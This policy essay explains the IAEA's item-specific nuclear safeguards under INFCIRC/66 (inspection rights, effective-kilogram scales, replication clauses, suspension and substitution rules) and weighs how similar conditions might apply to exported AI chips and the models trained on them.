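# Item-specific nuclear safeguards (INFCIRC/66) as a model for conditions on exported AI chips

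## Nuclear safeguards, AI chips and states that refuse comprehensive inspection

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, reporting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear items are not put to forbidden uses, above all weapons. The IAEA is an intergovernmental body, founded in 1957, with a 35-nation Board of Governors. The IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) explains that the Agency cannot apply safeguards inside a state without that state's consent. Joining the Agency does not give this consent, so the state has to negotiate a separate safeguards agreement.

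Most states have safeguards agreements that cover all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. India, Pakistan and Israel have agreements only for particular reactors, materials and equipment, most of which came under inspection because a foreign supplier required it. This narrower arrangement is relevant to exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, because suppliers set conditions on those too, and a government that would never open its whole AI sector to inspectors may still want the chips.

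### Why suppliers asked for inspection

The IAEA's safeguards rules of the 1960s, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), describe the technology of peaceful nuclear energy as "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes two routes from one to the other. The first is uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains less than one percent of it, most power reactors run on a few percent, and a weapon typically uses around 90 percent. An operator can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel so that they make weapon-usable uranium. The second route is plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel as a reactor runs and can be used in a bomb once a chemical plant has separated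 it from the spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing.

Baker writes that obtaining this material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and that design and assembly are relatively simple. A country that exports a reactor for generating electricity therefore also helps the buyer with part of the hardest step.

*Nuclear Safeguards* (2007), by David Fischer, a diplomat who helped draft the IAEA's statute, begins with a November 1945 declaration in which the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada tied the exchange of atomic knowledge to enforceable safeguards against its destructive use. In the 1950s the United States began to help other countries with research reactors, fuel and training under its Atoms for Peace programme. Recipients had to accept oversight, according to a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). By the end of 1959 the United States had cooperation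 agreements with 42 countries, and every agreement required safeguards.

At first, suppliers did any checking themselves. Fischer recalled that the IAEA of 1957 had no safeguards and nothing to apply them to, and that nuclear exports came under American or European safeguards or none. Many buyers wanted to keep it that way. According to a US State Department record, the Indian governor led the opposition when the IAEA Board first formally discussed safeguards. The Soviet Union likened IAEA safeguards to a spider's web that would ensnare developing countries. According to Fischer, India and its supporters dropped their opposition only when it became clear that they would have to accept inspection to get American civilian nuclear technology.

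After the Soviet Union changed its position in 1963, the Board could agree on a fuller system. Canada, Britain and the United States turned to the IAEA to monitor the reactors they were supplying to India, Japan and others. The rules for this monitoring are in a 1965 document, last revised in 1968 and known by its circular number, INFCIRC/66. Its safeguards are item-specific, which means they apply only to named facilities, equipment and materials, and to what a state makes with them.

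### One reactor inspected, the next one not

A state might have two reactors on neighbouring sites, one imported under safeguards and the other built by its own engineers. Under an item-specific agreement, inspectors visit the imported reactor, check its fuel and track the plutonium it produces, but they have no right to enter the domestic one. Under comprehensive safeguards, the state must declare both reactors, and inspectors check both.

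The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. It also requires these members to accept comprehensive safeguards, which suppliers call full-scope safeguards, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty had 191 parties by the time of the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

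Israel in 1989 came close to the imagined case. The IAEA study of that year listed a 5-megawatt research reactor and some US-supplied heavy water under safeguards, and a 26-megawatt reactor in the Negev desert outside them, which inspectors could not enter. The Negev reactor was not wholly home-made, since France helped build it, but that help did not come with IAEA inspection.

The difference in scope affects what the IAEA can conclude each year. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, which widens inspectors' access. For India, Israel and Pakistan, it concluded only that the items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities. That conclusion was correct even though India and Pakistan had openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998, because a state can comply fully with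 an item-specific agreement and still build weapons at facilities the agreement does not cover.

Comprehensive safeguards can leave nuclear activities hidden, because "comprehensive" describes what the state has promised to declare, and the state may lie. Iraq, a party to the NPT, ran an extensive weapons programme that inspectors did not detect before 1991, because they went only to the sites Iraq had declared. The additional protocol was a response to that failure. Signing an agreement does not guarantee access either. The EU (2026) noted in a statement to the IAEA Board that the Agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material Iran had earlier declared at several facilities. Still, an undeclared reactor violates a comprehensive agreement, whereas it may be lawful under an item-specific one.

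The older system is also still in use. Two IAEA officials, Eltayb and Tsvetkov (2023), reported in *Past, Current Status and the Future of Safeguards Implementation under INFCIRC/66/Rev.2* that the number of facilities and the amount of material under item-specific agreements were still increasing.

### AI chips, data centres and export licences

An advanced AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Neural networks, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, consist almost entirely of such operations. To train one, a developer feeds it text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that its output improves.

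A single chip is of little use for training or running a large AI model. Training a very large model in 2024 took roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to do this. Sixteen thousand such chips, sharing the work over a fast network, would need about 72 days. Running a finished model takes far less computation for each answer, but a large model may not fit in one chip's memory, and a popular service has millions of users. Companies therefore install the chips by the thousand in data centres, which have the electricity supply and cooling that the machines need.

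The same AI chips can be used for permitted and forbidden purposes, much as nuclear technology can be used for both power and weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, accepts that owners have legitimate reasons to run existing AI services on their chips. Its inspectors would have to distinguish that use from forbidden training.

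Few firms can produce such chips. Nvidia, in California, is the leading designer; AMD sells competing products, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. Most of these companies rely on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Chinese firms, led by Huawei, design their own chips and have them made in China on less advanced production lines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this concentration among the real parallels with nuclear material, along with dual use, high capital costs and the fact that the items can be counted. It also notes that detectors at borders can pick up the radiation from nuclear material, whereas chips emit none.

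Chip supply also becomes less concentrated soon after the chips leave the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces Nvidia's sales through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, then a handful of large distributors, and finally many small resellers around the world.

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. When an export requires a licence, the exporter must tell BIS which chips it wants to ship, how many, to whom and for what use. BIS may refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions. The exporter must also file the shipment's details electronically before the goods leave, so the government has a record of what was sent and to whom. A foreign company that unlawfully resells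 the chips also breaks American law, but Avellar and Grunewald caution that tracing chips through a foreign company's books may be impractical unless the two governments have agreed to cooperate.

An export licence with conditions resembles the American nuclear supply agreements of the 1950s more than it does an agreement with the IAEA. The supplier state grants the licence under its own law, and its officials or contractors check compliance. The receiving state may have promised nothing, and a licence condition cannot substitute for that state's consent to inspections on its territory.

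A customer can also use the chips without possessing them. Through remote access, or cloud computing, a company or government rents computing power over a network while the hardware stays in the provider's data centre, perhaps in a third country. The provider keeps the chips and can end the service, whereas a reactor vendor has no such control after delivery. Avellar and Grunewald treat remote access as something US export regulations might yet cover.

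### The argument and its premises

No comprehensive AI treaty exists. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Two months earlier, a candidate for Secretary-General had called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to the headline of Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

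*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" restrict exports of advanced chips, at least in large quantities, to any state that has not been found compliant with the safeguards of an international AI agency. A state that refused comprehensive inspection would therefore go without the chips. Refusal is a real possibility, since three states with significant nuclear programmes have stayed outside the NPT for more than half a century despite pressure and inducements.

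The item-specific model suggests a different way to deal with a non-party state, meaning one that has not accepted the comprehensive obligations. Suppliers would sell it chips or rent it computing power on condition that it accepts inspection of what they supply. This inspection could at best verify part of what the state does with AI, in the same narrow form as the IAEA's yearly finding on India, Israel and Pakistan. Inspectors might report, for example, that 50,000 named chips stayed in a named data centre and were not used to train any model above an agreed size, but this finding would not cover any other data centre.

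Baker gives a reason to think that even this would be worth having. He observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and that IAEA inspection grew from research reactors to every nuclear facility in a state. He recommends that governments start with an incomplete system for AI whose gaps they can close quickly if the political will arises. Avellar and Grunewald likewise see export checks as a trial of methods that a broader agreement could use. Some of the tools overlap, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists both custody records for chips and shared export controls. But the nuclear history may be weaker evidence than Baker's use of it suggests, because the order of the systems does not show that the weaker ones helped bring about the stronger ones. On Baker's own account, Iraq's near success in building a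 weapon drove governments to strengthen inspection in the 1990s.

For inspection of supplied chips or computing to do what its advocates hope, six things have to be true.

1. **Suppliers can define the item and follow it.** The item might be a chip, a server or an hour of rented computing. A reactor stays where its builders put it, while a chip can travel in a parcel. The condition may also have to reach derived products, such as a model that the state trains on supplied chips and can then copy like any other file.

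2. **Inspectors can check it.** They need to establish where the chips are and, much harder, what the chips compute. They have to do so at a tolerable cost and without exposing commercial or military secrets.

3. **Inspection of the item gives evidence about the state's other activities.** If imported chips take over a country's civilian work, its domestic chips become available for work that nobody checks. Economists call a resource fungible when it can free another in this way. A perfect inspection record would then be compatible with the very programme that worried the supplier.

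4. **The state will accept inspection.** India accepted it in the 1960s for the sake of technology it could not easily get elsewhere. A state with its own chip industry, or with a less demanding supplier, has less reason to.

5. **A breach has consequences.** Detection deters a government only if it expects the supplier, or other states, to act on what inspectors find.

6. **Partial inspection does not undermine a wider agreement.** It might train inspectors and accustom governments to being inspected. It might equally reward the states that hold out, by giving them the chips without the obligations that everyone else has accepted.

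## What a state promises about a supplied item, and what inspectors may do

The IAEA's first item-specific rules, from 1961, covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, which in practice meant research reactors. In 1963 the Board agreed to extend the rules to reactors of any size. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* connects this step with sales of power reactors to India and Japan, since the Agency could not have inspected these reactors under the 1961 rules.

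Few people could follow the 1961 text, so a working group rewrote it. The Board approved the result, INFCIRC/66, in 1965 with no votes against. Revisions in 1966 and 1968 added procedures for reprocessing plants and for plants that convert uranium or make it into fuel. Fischer recalled that nobody thought it necessary to cover enrichment plants, because states without nuclear weapons did not yet have any. The 1968 text, the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968), has 85 numbered paragraphs and two annexes.

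### How the rules come to bind a state

These paragraphs are standard terms. Under paragraph 4, they bind a state only when it has a safeguards agreement in force with the IAEA, and only as far as that agreement adopts them. The Board decides which provisions each agreement needs, considering the form and amount of the help supplied and how far that help could serve a military purpose.

Paragraph 15 allows safeguards to arise in three ways. In one, the IAEA arranges the supply itself, as an Agency project, and includes safeguards in the project agreement. Argentina agreed to supply fuel for an Iranian research reactor under such an agreement, according to the 1989 IAEA study. In another, more common way, two states make their own supply deal and all the parties ask the IAEA to inspect. The IAEA still needs an agreement with the state it will inspect.

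A state may also ask for inspection of its own activities. The United States persuaded the Thai delegation to propose this clause at the 1956 conference that settled the IAEA's Statute, and most of those present thought it naive. Fischer, who was there, wrote, "What nation in its right mind would inflict safeguards upon itself?" The clause later became the legal basis for inspection under the NPT. In item-specific agreements, though, the request is often less spontaneous than it sounds. According to the IAEA study, a state may submit a plant it built alone, but it usually submits items that a supplier provided under a cooperation agreement.

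Inspection of exported chips would most resemble inspection under a supply deal between two states that ask the Agency to apply safeguards, with an export licence replacing the deal.

### The promise about "any military purpose"

In a safeguards agreement, the state promises not to use the items concerned "to further any military purpose" and allows the IAEA to check. The quoted wording comes from the Agency's 1956 Statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The promise covers the items on an inventory that the Agency maintains using information from the recipient and sometimes the supplier.

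A state's promise about a supplied item rules out more than bombs. *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) lists other uses that the promise could forbid: naval propulsion reactors, munitions made from natural or depleted uranium, and the testing of military materials in a research reactor. Comprehensive agreements under the NPT are more permissive. They are meant to verify that material does not go into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, and they include a procedure for withdrawing material from inspection to fuel, for example, a nuclear-powered warship. An item-specific agreement covers fewer of a state's facilities but forbids more uses of the ones it covers.

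The older wording was weaker than the NPT's on one point. In the 1960s and 1970s several governments seriously considered using nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and a state could argue that such an explosion furthered no military purpose. The NPT rules out this argument because its ban covers every nuclear explosive device. India, outside the treaty, called its 1974 test peaceful. According to *IAEA and International Safeguards*, the plants that produced the plutonium for that test were not under IAEA safeguards, so the test did not break an IAEA agreement. But another state could have made the same claim about safeguarded plutonium.

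In response, the IAEA's Director General told the Board in February 1975 that the existing promise already ruled out developing, making or testing nuclear explosives of any kind. Many later agreements also contain an explicit ban, according to the IAEA study. The ban would have been unnecessary if everyone had accepted the Director General's reading, so governments probably did not want to depend on that reading.

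A promise this broad is also hard to verify. Bytchkov and Carlson point out that inspectors would need a complete list of forbidden military uses and a detectable sign of each. In practice the Agency concentrated on nuclear explosives and the material needed to make them. Its technical aim became the timely detection of a missing "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for one weapon.

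Specialists distinguish two kinds of breach. Diversion is the undeclared removal of safeguarded material. Misuse is the use of a safeguarded plant for a forbidden purpose, such as irradiating undeclared uranium. Bytchkov and Carlson consider diversion much easier to detect, because inspectors can measure the material present and compare it with the accounts. The documents of the 1960s gave no examples of misuse and did not explain how an inspector would notice it. Later inspection criteria required inspectors to compare a reactor's operating reports with its past operation and with similar reactors elsewhere.

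Chips present the same two problems. Diversion would mean a missing chip, and misuse would mean a forbidden computation on a chip that is where it should be. Misuse is the greater worry, since a state can train a forbidden model without moving any chips. If a state promised not to use the chips for any military purpose, inspectors would have to decide whether an army's use of a translation program would break that promise. A limit on the number of operations in a training run would at least give them something to measure.

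### From the supplier's inspectors to the Agency's

Suppliers did the checking in the 1950s. In September 1958, Japan proposed that the IAEA take over the checking under Japan's agreement with the United States. The United States agreed that the IAEA would do so when it was ready.

On 23 September 1963 the United States, Japan and the IAEA signed an agreement that placed all American-supplied nuclear plants and fuel in Japan under IAEA safeguards. These included two large reactors and 11 smaller reactors and test assemblies. Under paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/66, the Agency takes over inspection from a supplier only if the arrangement is essentially consistent with the Agency's own principles and procedures, so two governments cannot use the Agency to endorse a much weaker system.

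The United States decided to insist on IAEA safeguards in all new or amended agreements, except those with EURATOM, the European Community's nuclear organisation. Britain did the same. Japan wanted this change, but every other American partner objected strenuously, according to Fischer. They apparently preferred the American inspectors, whom they knew and got on with, to strangers who might be citizens of a hostile state. They gave in because many agreements were due for amendment and they still depended on American nuclear supplies. In mid-1964 the IAEA had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. By mid-1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors and four other plants.

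The partners' preference for friendly inspectors is a reason to use independent ones. A supplier's official may hesitate to report trouble at a plant owned by an ally or a good customer. IAEA staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and member states undertake not to try to influence them. Independent findings are also useful to more countries. The IAEA study describes safeguards as a source of evidence from which all member states can draw conclusions. A neighbour that distrusts both supplier and recipient has little reason to believe a report exchanged only between those two.

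The recipient also gains some protection. Under paragraph 14 the Agency may not pass what it learns to any state, apart from limited information that the Board needs for its work. In return, the supplier no longer decides when to inspect or sees everything that the inspectors see. A government that buys American chips may be reluctant to let American officials into its data centres. A body with a similar duty of secrecy could ease that concern, but the history suggests that some buyers would find unfamiliar inspectors worse than American ones.

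### What inspectors may do

The state submits a plant's design information before the Agency takes over safeguards there, and again before the operator makes a significant modification. The Agency reviews the design only to satisfy itself that it can apply safeguards effectively. The Statute went further and provided for the Agency to approve a design according to whether it would further a military purpose. Bytchkov and Carlson explain that most safeguards agreements would not give the Agency this authority, and that almost any nuclear plant could contribute to a weapon anyway.

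The state must then ensure that the plant keeps two sets of records. Accounting records show how much safeguarded material there is, and operating records show how the plant has run. The state proposes a system of records, agrees on it with the Agency, and keeps the records for at least two years.

The state compiles routine reports from these records, between two and twelve a year for a reactor and one a month for a reprocessing plant. Each report covers the material's quantity, composition, form and location, what the plant has done since the last report and, as far as possible, what it will do before the next one. The state must also send a special report without delay after some events, including an accident that may have destroyed or damaged safeguarded material and any loss larger than the plant's normal operating losses.

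Inspectors compare all this with the plant itself, and paragraphs 49 to 54 provide for three kinds of visit:

- **Initial inspections** establish whether the builders followed the design that the Agency reviewed. At a reactor, one of them should if possible come just before the first chain reaction. The Agency can make these visits only if the safeguards agreement provides for them.
- **Routine inspections** are the regular visits. Inspectors audit the records, measure and sample the material, and check the plant's instruments and operations.
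- **Special inspections** follow when a report raises questions or when something unforeseen requires immediate action. The Agency must tell the Board afterwards why it carried out the inspection and what it found.

Even a special inspection is confined to items under safeguards, so inspectors cannot use one to enter an unsafeguarded domestic reactor next door. Within a safeguarded plant, however, INFCIRC/66 gives inspectors more freedom than the later NPT system. Fischer explains that INFCIRC/66 did not limit where they could go. When the leading industrial states realised that the NPT would open all of their own nuclear plants to inspection, they negotiated rules that confined routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" and made them less frequent. Governments may therefore accept deeper inspection of a few imported items than of everything they own.

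### Limits on the inspectors

A separate document, the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), governs the visits. The Director General proposes each inspector by name, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If a state keeps refusing, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. Fischer adds that the Board wanted an informal conversation before any formal proposal. This would spare governments the embarrassment of an open refusal if, for instance, apartheid South Africa rejected a black inspector or Israel rejected an Arab one.

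The state receives at least a week's notice of an ordinary inspection, including the inspectors' names, their approximate times of arrival and departure, and a list of what they will inspect. Notice of a special inspection need not exceed 24 hours. The state chooses the inspectors' route and may send officials with them, as long as the officials do not delay them. If the state disagrees with the inspectors' report, it may send its own to the Board.

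A week's notice of an inspection does limited harm when inspectors are counting fuel, because an operator who has removed some must replace it or falsify the accounts. The same notice would matter more at a data centre, where an operator could stop a forbidden computation within minutes and use the rest of the week to alter the logs.

INFCIRC/66 also requires the Agency to keep the number, duration and intensity of inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards, and to avoid hampering the state's economic or technological development. Inspectors must protect commercial and industrial secrets, and they may not operate a plant or direct its staff. An inspector who finds plutonium missing can therefore report the loss but cannot shut down the reactor. Under paragraph 11, the Agency may not even ask a state to stop building or running a plant unless the Board has explicitly decided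 that it should.

### How often inspectors may come

The Agency needed a common measure for stocks as different as natural uranium and separated plutonium. INFCIRC/66 uses the effective kilogram, which weights material by its usefulness for weapons. One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium with an enrichment of 1 percent or more, the formula is

effective kilograms = *m* × *e*²

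where *m* is the weight of the uranium in kilograms and *e* is its enrichment as a fraction. Natural uranium, at about 0.7 percent, counts for one ten-thousandth of its weight.

Squaring the enrichment gives extra weight to concentrated material. Twenty tonnes of uranium enriched to 3 percent contain 600 kilograms of uranium-235 and count as 18 effective kilograms. Twenty kilograms enriched to 90 percent contain only 18 kilograms of uranium-235 but count as 16.2 effective kilograms, almost as much, because the uranium is already enriched to a level typical of a weapon.

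Paragraph 57 sets the maximum number of routine inspections a year for a reactor, based on effective kilograms. The maximum is zero up to 1 effective kilogram and one above 1 and up to 5. It rises by one for each further band of five, reaching twelve for reactors between 55 and 60. Above 60, inspectors have a right of access at all times. They may come without the usual notice where effective safeguards require it, under procedures the state has agreed to.

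The Agency uses the largest of three figures for each reactor: the material in the plant, the material that enters it in a year at full capacity, and the most plutonium or other special fissionable material it could produce in a year. Each example below assumes that the figure shown is the largest of the three.

| Largest figure for the reactor | Calculation | Effective kilograms | Maximum routine inspections a year |
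|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes of natural uranium | 100,000 × 0.0001 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90% | 20 × 0.9² | 16.2 | 4 |
| 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3% | 20,000 × 0.03² | 18 | 4 |
| Capacity to produce 70 kg of plutonium a year | 70 × 1 | 70 | Access at all times |

A reactor holding 100 tonnes of natural uranium would receive at most two routine inspections a year on the basis of its fuel alone. If it could also make 70 kilograms of plutonium a year, inspectors could come at any time. The operator cannot avoid this by running the reactor at low power, because the table uses the reactor's potential output, not its actual output.

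These numbers are maximums, and the Agency may inspect less often. Under paragraph 58, it decides how often to inspect by considering the type of reactor, the material in it, and whether the state has a plant for reprocessing spent fuel. The last factor is unusual in an item-specific system because it concerns the state's other capabilities. A reactor's plutonium is more worrying in a country that can separate it, even if the reprocessing plant is not under safeguards.

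The thresholds for constant access are lower for plants that handle material in more accessible forms. Inspectors have access to a reprocessing plant at all times once its annual throughput exceeds 5 effective kilograms, whereas the threshold for a reactor is 60. For reprocessing plants above 60, the IAEA rules envisage continuous inspection. Plants that convert uranium or make fuel are also open to inspectors at all times above 5 effective kilograms. A sealed store of natural uranium receives only one routine inspection a year.

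### A comparable scale for chips

Under these rules, inspectors get more access to plants that could contribute more to a weapon. An agreement on exported chips would need a similar sliding scale, because inspectors could not visit every university with a few dozen chips, and they would learn too little about the largest data centres from a fixed number of visits per site.

The number of operations that a site's connected chips could carry out in a year would be a better counterpart to a reactor's potential production than the number of chips. A chip count has the same flaw as the weight of uranium. Some chips are much faster than others, and a thousand chips on one fast network can train a model that the same thousand could not train if scattered across a country.

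At the chip speed assumed in the earlier example, a site with 1,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, a third of the number used to train a very large model in 2024. A site with 16,000 chips could complete five such training runs a year. An agreement might allow one routine visit a year to the smaller site and access at all times to the larger one, regardless of what the owners said they were using the chips for. Following paragraph 58, it could also allow more frequent visits in a state with a large stock of chips outside the agreement.

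This scale would become outdated faster than the nuclear one. Uranium enriched to 90 percent is as useful for a weapon now as it was in 1968, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A data centre that was too small to matter when the agreement was signed might be large enough to train a forbidden model a few years later.

INFCIRC/66 provides for periodic review of its principles and procedures, and Eltayb and Tsvetkov cite that clause in support of newer methods such as sending data from a plant directly to IAEA headquarters. But reviewing the general rules does not necessarily change agreements already in force. Under paragraph 6, agreements based on the 1961 rules continue under those rules unless every state party to them asks for the new ones. If a chip agreement worked the same way, an importing state could keep an outdated scale by not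 asking for the new one, so suppliers would need to include automatic revision from the start.

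## How safeguards follow products, mixtures and replacements

The list of items under safeguards in a state changes from year to year. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, a fuel factory mixes imported uranium with domestic uranium, and an operator may want to exchange one batch for another. INFCIRC/66 has rules for each case. No agreement on AI chips contains such rules, so applying them to chips only illustrates what a supplier would have to decide.

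### What a supplied reactor or supplied fuel brings under safeguards

Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/66, the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), applies safeguards to material that a supplier provided or the state submitted. It also applies them to material that the state produces, processes or uses in a safeguarded facility, or produces by using other safeguarded material.

Suppose a state imports a reactor under safeguards and loads it with uranium from its own mines. The uranium comes under safeguards because it is in that reactor, and so does the plutonium that forms in it. If the state separates the plutonium and makes it into fuel for a domestic reactor, inspectors follow the fuel there. The plutonium that this fuel produces also comes under safeguards, at least in part, and so do later generations of plutonium.

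Inspectors have access to the domestic reactor only while it holds safeguarded fuel. According to the 1989 IAEA study, the Agency's inventory has three parts. The main part lists supplied items and their products, the subsidiary part lists other facilities while they hold such material, and the inactive part lists material that is exempt or on which the Agency has suspended safeguards. The domestic reactor belongs in the subsidiary part, so it leaves the list when the operator removes the fuel. Inspectors then lose access to the reactor but continue to track the fuel.

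A data centre full of supplied chips would resemble the imported reactor, and a model trained there would resemble the plutonium. Wording as broad as paragraph 19 would also cover a domestic model that a company only ran or adjusted on the supplied chips, just as paragraph 19 covers domestic uranium. If the company then moved the model to a domestic data centre, inspectors could visit that centre for as long as the model stayed there.

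This works badly once a model is copied. Removing a kilogram of plutonium leaves a shortage that inspectors can measure, but copying a model leaves the original intact. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. If a company installed the model in 200 data centres, the subsidiary list would need 200 new entries, and inspectors would know of each one only if the company reported it.

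### Plants built from supplied designs

A state can also learn from an imported plant and build a second one itself. If the second plant contained no supplied equipment or material, paragraph 19 would not apply to it. Some agreements of the 1970s therefore included a replication clause, which extended safeguards to copies.

*The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 18 March 1976* (IAEA, 1976), for example, covers a reprocessing plant that France intended to build in Pakistan. Pakistan promised not to use the plant to make weapons or for any military purpose. The promise also covered any other reprocessing plant "designed, constructed or operated on the basis of or by the use of" French technological information. France decided which information counted, but could not include anything already available to the public.

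Copying is hard to prove, because two plants that use the same chemistry will look alike anyway. The agreement therefore presumed that any Pakistani plant using solvent extraction, the standard chemical method of reprocessing, was a copy if Pakistan designed, built or operated it within a certain period. The two governments were to agree on the length of this period and tell the Agency. It was probably 20 years. The State Department's *Telegram 40475 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Pakistan* records a Pakistani official's offer to accept a "20 year period" in a closed session of the Board, but not in public.

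Under its safeguards agreement with France and the IAEA, Pakistan had to report any copy to the Agency, and France could do so after consulting Pakistan. If a copy appeared after the agreement ended, the agreement would come back into force. The IAEA's (1977) agreement with France and South Africa also extended safeguards to facilities and equipment based on transferred technology, and to the resulting nuclear fuel.

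France backed out of the Pakistani project, partly because the United States encouraged it to, and Pakistan secretly tried to continue building the plant, according to the National Security Archive. The wording of the 1976 agreement would still have covered a plant that Pakistan finished with French information. But the United States did not rely on future inspections, and in November 1978 it and Britain urged other suppliers to deny Pakistan sensitive technology and equipment. A replication clause gives inspectors the legal right to inspect a copied plant, but someone still has to find the plant and report it.

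A chip agreement could include a similar presumption. For example, every domestic AI chip above a certain speed might count as a copy of the supplied one for ten years after the first delivery. The supplier would not have to prove that anyone had copied a design. But the presumption would also cover chips that domestic engineers had designed independently, so a country with an established chip industry, such as China, would have a great deal to lose by accepting it. The exception for public information would also matter more, since developers have published many of the methods for training models.

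### Small amounts, loans and exchanges

Paragraphs 21 to 27 set out how material can leave safeguards, temporarily or for good. The simplest way is an exemption for small amounts. If the state asks, the Agency exempts up to 1 kilogram of material usable in weapons or reactors, again weighted by enrichment. This allowance covers 1 kilogram of plutonium, about 1.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, or about 222 kilograms enriched to 3 percent. Separate allowances cover less sensitive material, including 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Material from very small reactors is also exempt, as long as the state's exempt reactors do not exceed 6 megawatts of heat in total.

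These limits apply to the state as a whole. Chip exemptions would need a national limit too. A supplier might reasonably exempt any university or company with no more than 50 chips, but a thousand such customers could have 50,000 chips in total, about three times the 16,000 in the earlier example's cluster. A national limit would stop a government from assembling a large cluster out of exempt purchases, if inspectors could trace those purchases.

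**Suspension** temporarily releases material from safeguards. The Agency may suspend safeguards on limited amounts of material while the state sends it elsewhere for processing, testing or research. The state can obtain a suspension for larger amounts of spent fuel sent for reprocessing if it puts other material under safeguards in the meantime. For example, it can release the plutonium in the fuel for up to six months by submitting uranium enriched to at least 90 percent and containing the same weight of uranium-235 as the plutonium. If the plutonium never comes back, the Agency still has an equal weight of weapon-usable material under inspection.

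Safeguards on chips would also need to be suspended at times, because chips break down and are sent away for repair. The draft of India's agreement that the IAEA (2008) put to its Board already suspends safeguards on parts that an operator removes from a listed facility for maintenance or repair. However, six months would be a long time to suspend safeguards on a large number of chips. The 16,000 chips in the earlier example could train two very large models in that period, and placing substitute chips under safeguards would not undo the training.

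**Substitution** is permanent. If the Agency agrees, the state places material from its own unsafeguarded stock under safeguards, and the Agency releases the original material. The replacement must normally be the same element, with at least the same weight of fissionable isotopes and a similar or higher concentration of them. If a state exchanges 10 kilograms of plutonium from a supplied reactor for 10 kilograms of equivalent domestic plutonium, 10 kilograms remain under safeguards and the state has no more unsafeguarded plutonium than before.

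India's agreement also allows substitution of heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. It contains other flexible provisions. In *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, Robertson and Carlson urged India to give up those that help it use safeguarded items to produce unsafeguarded material.

Letting a state replace a supplied chip with a domestic one of equal speed would give a weaker guarantee than letting it replace plutonium with an equal amount. The domestic chip might have less memory or a slower connection to its neighbours, which would make it less useful for training a large model, or it might be near the end of its life. An equal exchange does no harm if the supplier wants to know how much computing power a data centre has, but it defeats the purpose if the supplier fears that the state will send the chip to a third country or take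 it apart to study the design. Inspectors would need to check serial numbers in either case, because an unreported exchange would leave the number of chips unchanged.

**Termination** ends safeguards altogether. The Agency can terminate safeguards on material that the state has used up, diluted until it has no relevant nuclear use, or lost beyond practical recovery. It can also terminate them when the state returns material to the supplier, but only if the state has first separated out the plutonium that formed in it or safeguards on that plutonium have already ended. Similarly, domestic uranium that came under safeguards only because it was used in a supplied reactor can be released from them after the state has removed it from the reactor and extracted the plutonium, which stays under safeguards.

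A chip agreement should keep the same distinction between the machine and its product. Returning the chips to the supplier would end inspection of them, but the models trained on them would remain in the state. A state could also offer to delete a model to end safeguards on it, but inspectors who watch the deletion cannot establish that no other copy exists.

### Mixed fuel

A domestic reactor might run partly on safeguarded fuel and partly on the state's own. The two kinds of fuel produce plutonium together, and the Agency needs a rule for how much of it to cover. Paragraph 23 uses the ratio

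*r* = fissionable isotopes in the safeguarded fuel ÷ fissionable isotopes in all the fuel

If the ratio *r* is below 0.3, that fraction of the plutonium comes under safeguards. If it is 0.3 or above, all of the plutonium does. For a reactor that makes 100 kilograms of plutonium, safeguards would therefore cover 20 kilograms at an *r* of 0.2 and all 100 at 0.3. The Agency recalculates the ratio whenever the operator changes the fuel.

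An operator who wants to keep plutonium from being inspected has a reason to stay just below 0.3. But this does not help if the reactor itself is under safeguards, because all the plutonium made there is then covered, wherever the fuel came from.

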